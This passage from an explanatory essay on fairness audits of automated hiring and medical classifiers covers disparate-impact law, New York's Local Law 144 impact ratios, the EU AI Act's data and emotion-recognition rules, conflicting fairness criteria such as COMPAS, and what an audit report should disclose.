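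But the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review pointed out in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An applicant could still sue an employer that stopped measuring selection rates because federal agencies had lost interest.

The law also limits how an employer may close a gap. The Office of Legal Counsel discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable if it had used the results. Title VII also forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds are therefore legally risky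 in hiring, even where they would equalise error rates.

### New York's impact ratios and the EU AI Act

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of many automated hiring tools. The employer must publish a summary. The main measure is

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most-selected group

The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 for women and keep using the software.

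If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a gap among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, made up of 16 men and 4 women, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. An auditor should also report the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

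The EU AI Act regulates data more than results. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. It doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a threshold. It also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as race, under strict safeguards when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

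Under the EU AI Act, hiring tools are generally high-risk systems, and so is X-ray software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. Biometric verification is not on the high-risk list if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for hiring tools and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates currently in force are in the Act's latest consolidated text.

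Some face analysis tools are unlawful whatever a fairness audit finds. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Under the Act, inferring from a smile that an applicant is happy counts as emotion recognition, but only detecting the smile does not.

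New York's rule, Article 10 and NIST's tests don't require counterfactual images. A company can report a flip rate in addition to these measurements, but not in place of an impact ratio that the law requires.

### One criterion or several?

The best argument for a single criterion is that it makes a developer accountable. If an auditor calculates five measures for several groups, a company can advertise whichever one its classifier passes, and a critic can cite whichever one it fails. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair classifier has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Choosing one criterion and one limit before the test prevents either side from picking its measure afterwards.

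The criteria can also conflict. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the tool's false positive rates differed by race, while other researchers found that its positive predictions were about equally reliable across races. Both findings were correct. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, it generally can't be fair in both senses, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness takes priority.

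The best argument for reporting several criteria is that improving one measure can worsen a problem that nobody is measuring. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, pairing reduced flips but did not close the group gap. The hospital's classifier could satisfy equalized odds while many of its predictions depended on the patient's group. Reporting only the successful measure would have misled readers in both cases.

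These arguments are compatible because the mathematical conflict only limits which criteria a classifier can satisfy, and an auditor can still report all of them. The sensible policy is to name one criterion in advance as the basis for the decision and publish the others too. For the X-ray classifier, the deciding criterion might be a minimum true positive rate in every group, with the gap, the false positive rates and any flip rate as further evidence. A hospital that overrides the deciding criterion should have to explain why.

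### What an audit report should disclose

- The question the audit answers, the deciding criterion and its limit, and the date someone chose them
- The version of the classifier, the threshold in use and how the test images compare with those it will receive in practice
- Who recorded the sensitive attribute and the labels, and how
- True and false positives and negatives for each group, or only selection counts if there are no reliable labels, with margins of error
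- For a counterfactual test, the causal model, the features that changed, the generator, the number of rejected edits and the result of a control edit
- Flips in each direction, separately for each defensible version of the counterfactual
- Every other fairness measure the auditor calculated, including those the classifier failed
- Who paid for the audit, and what the developer changed after seeing the results
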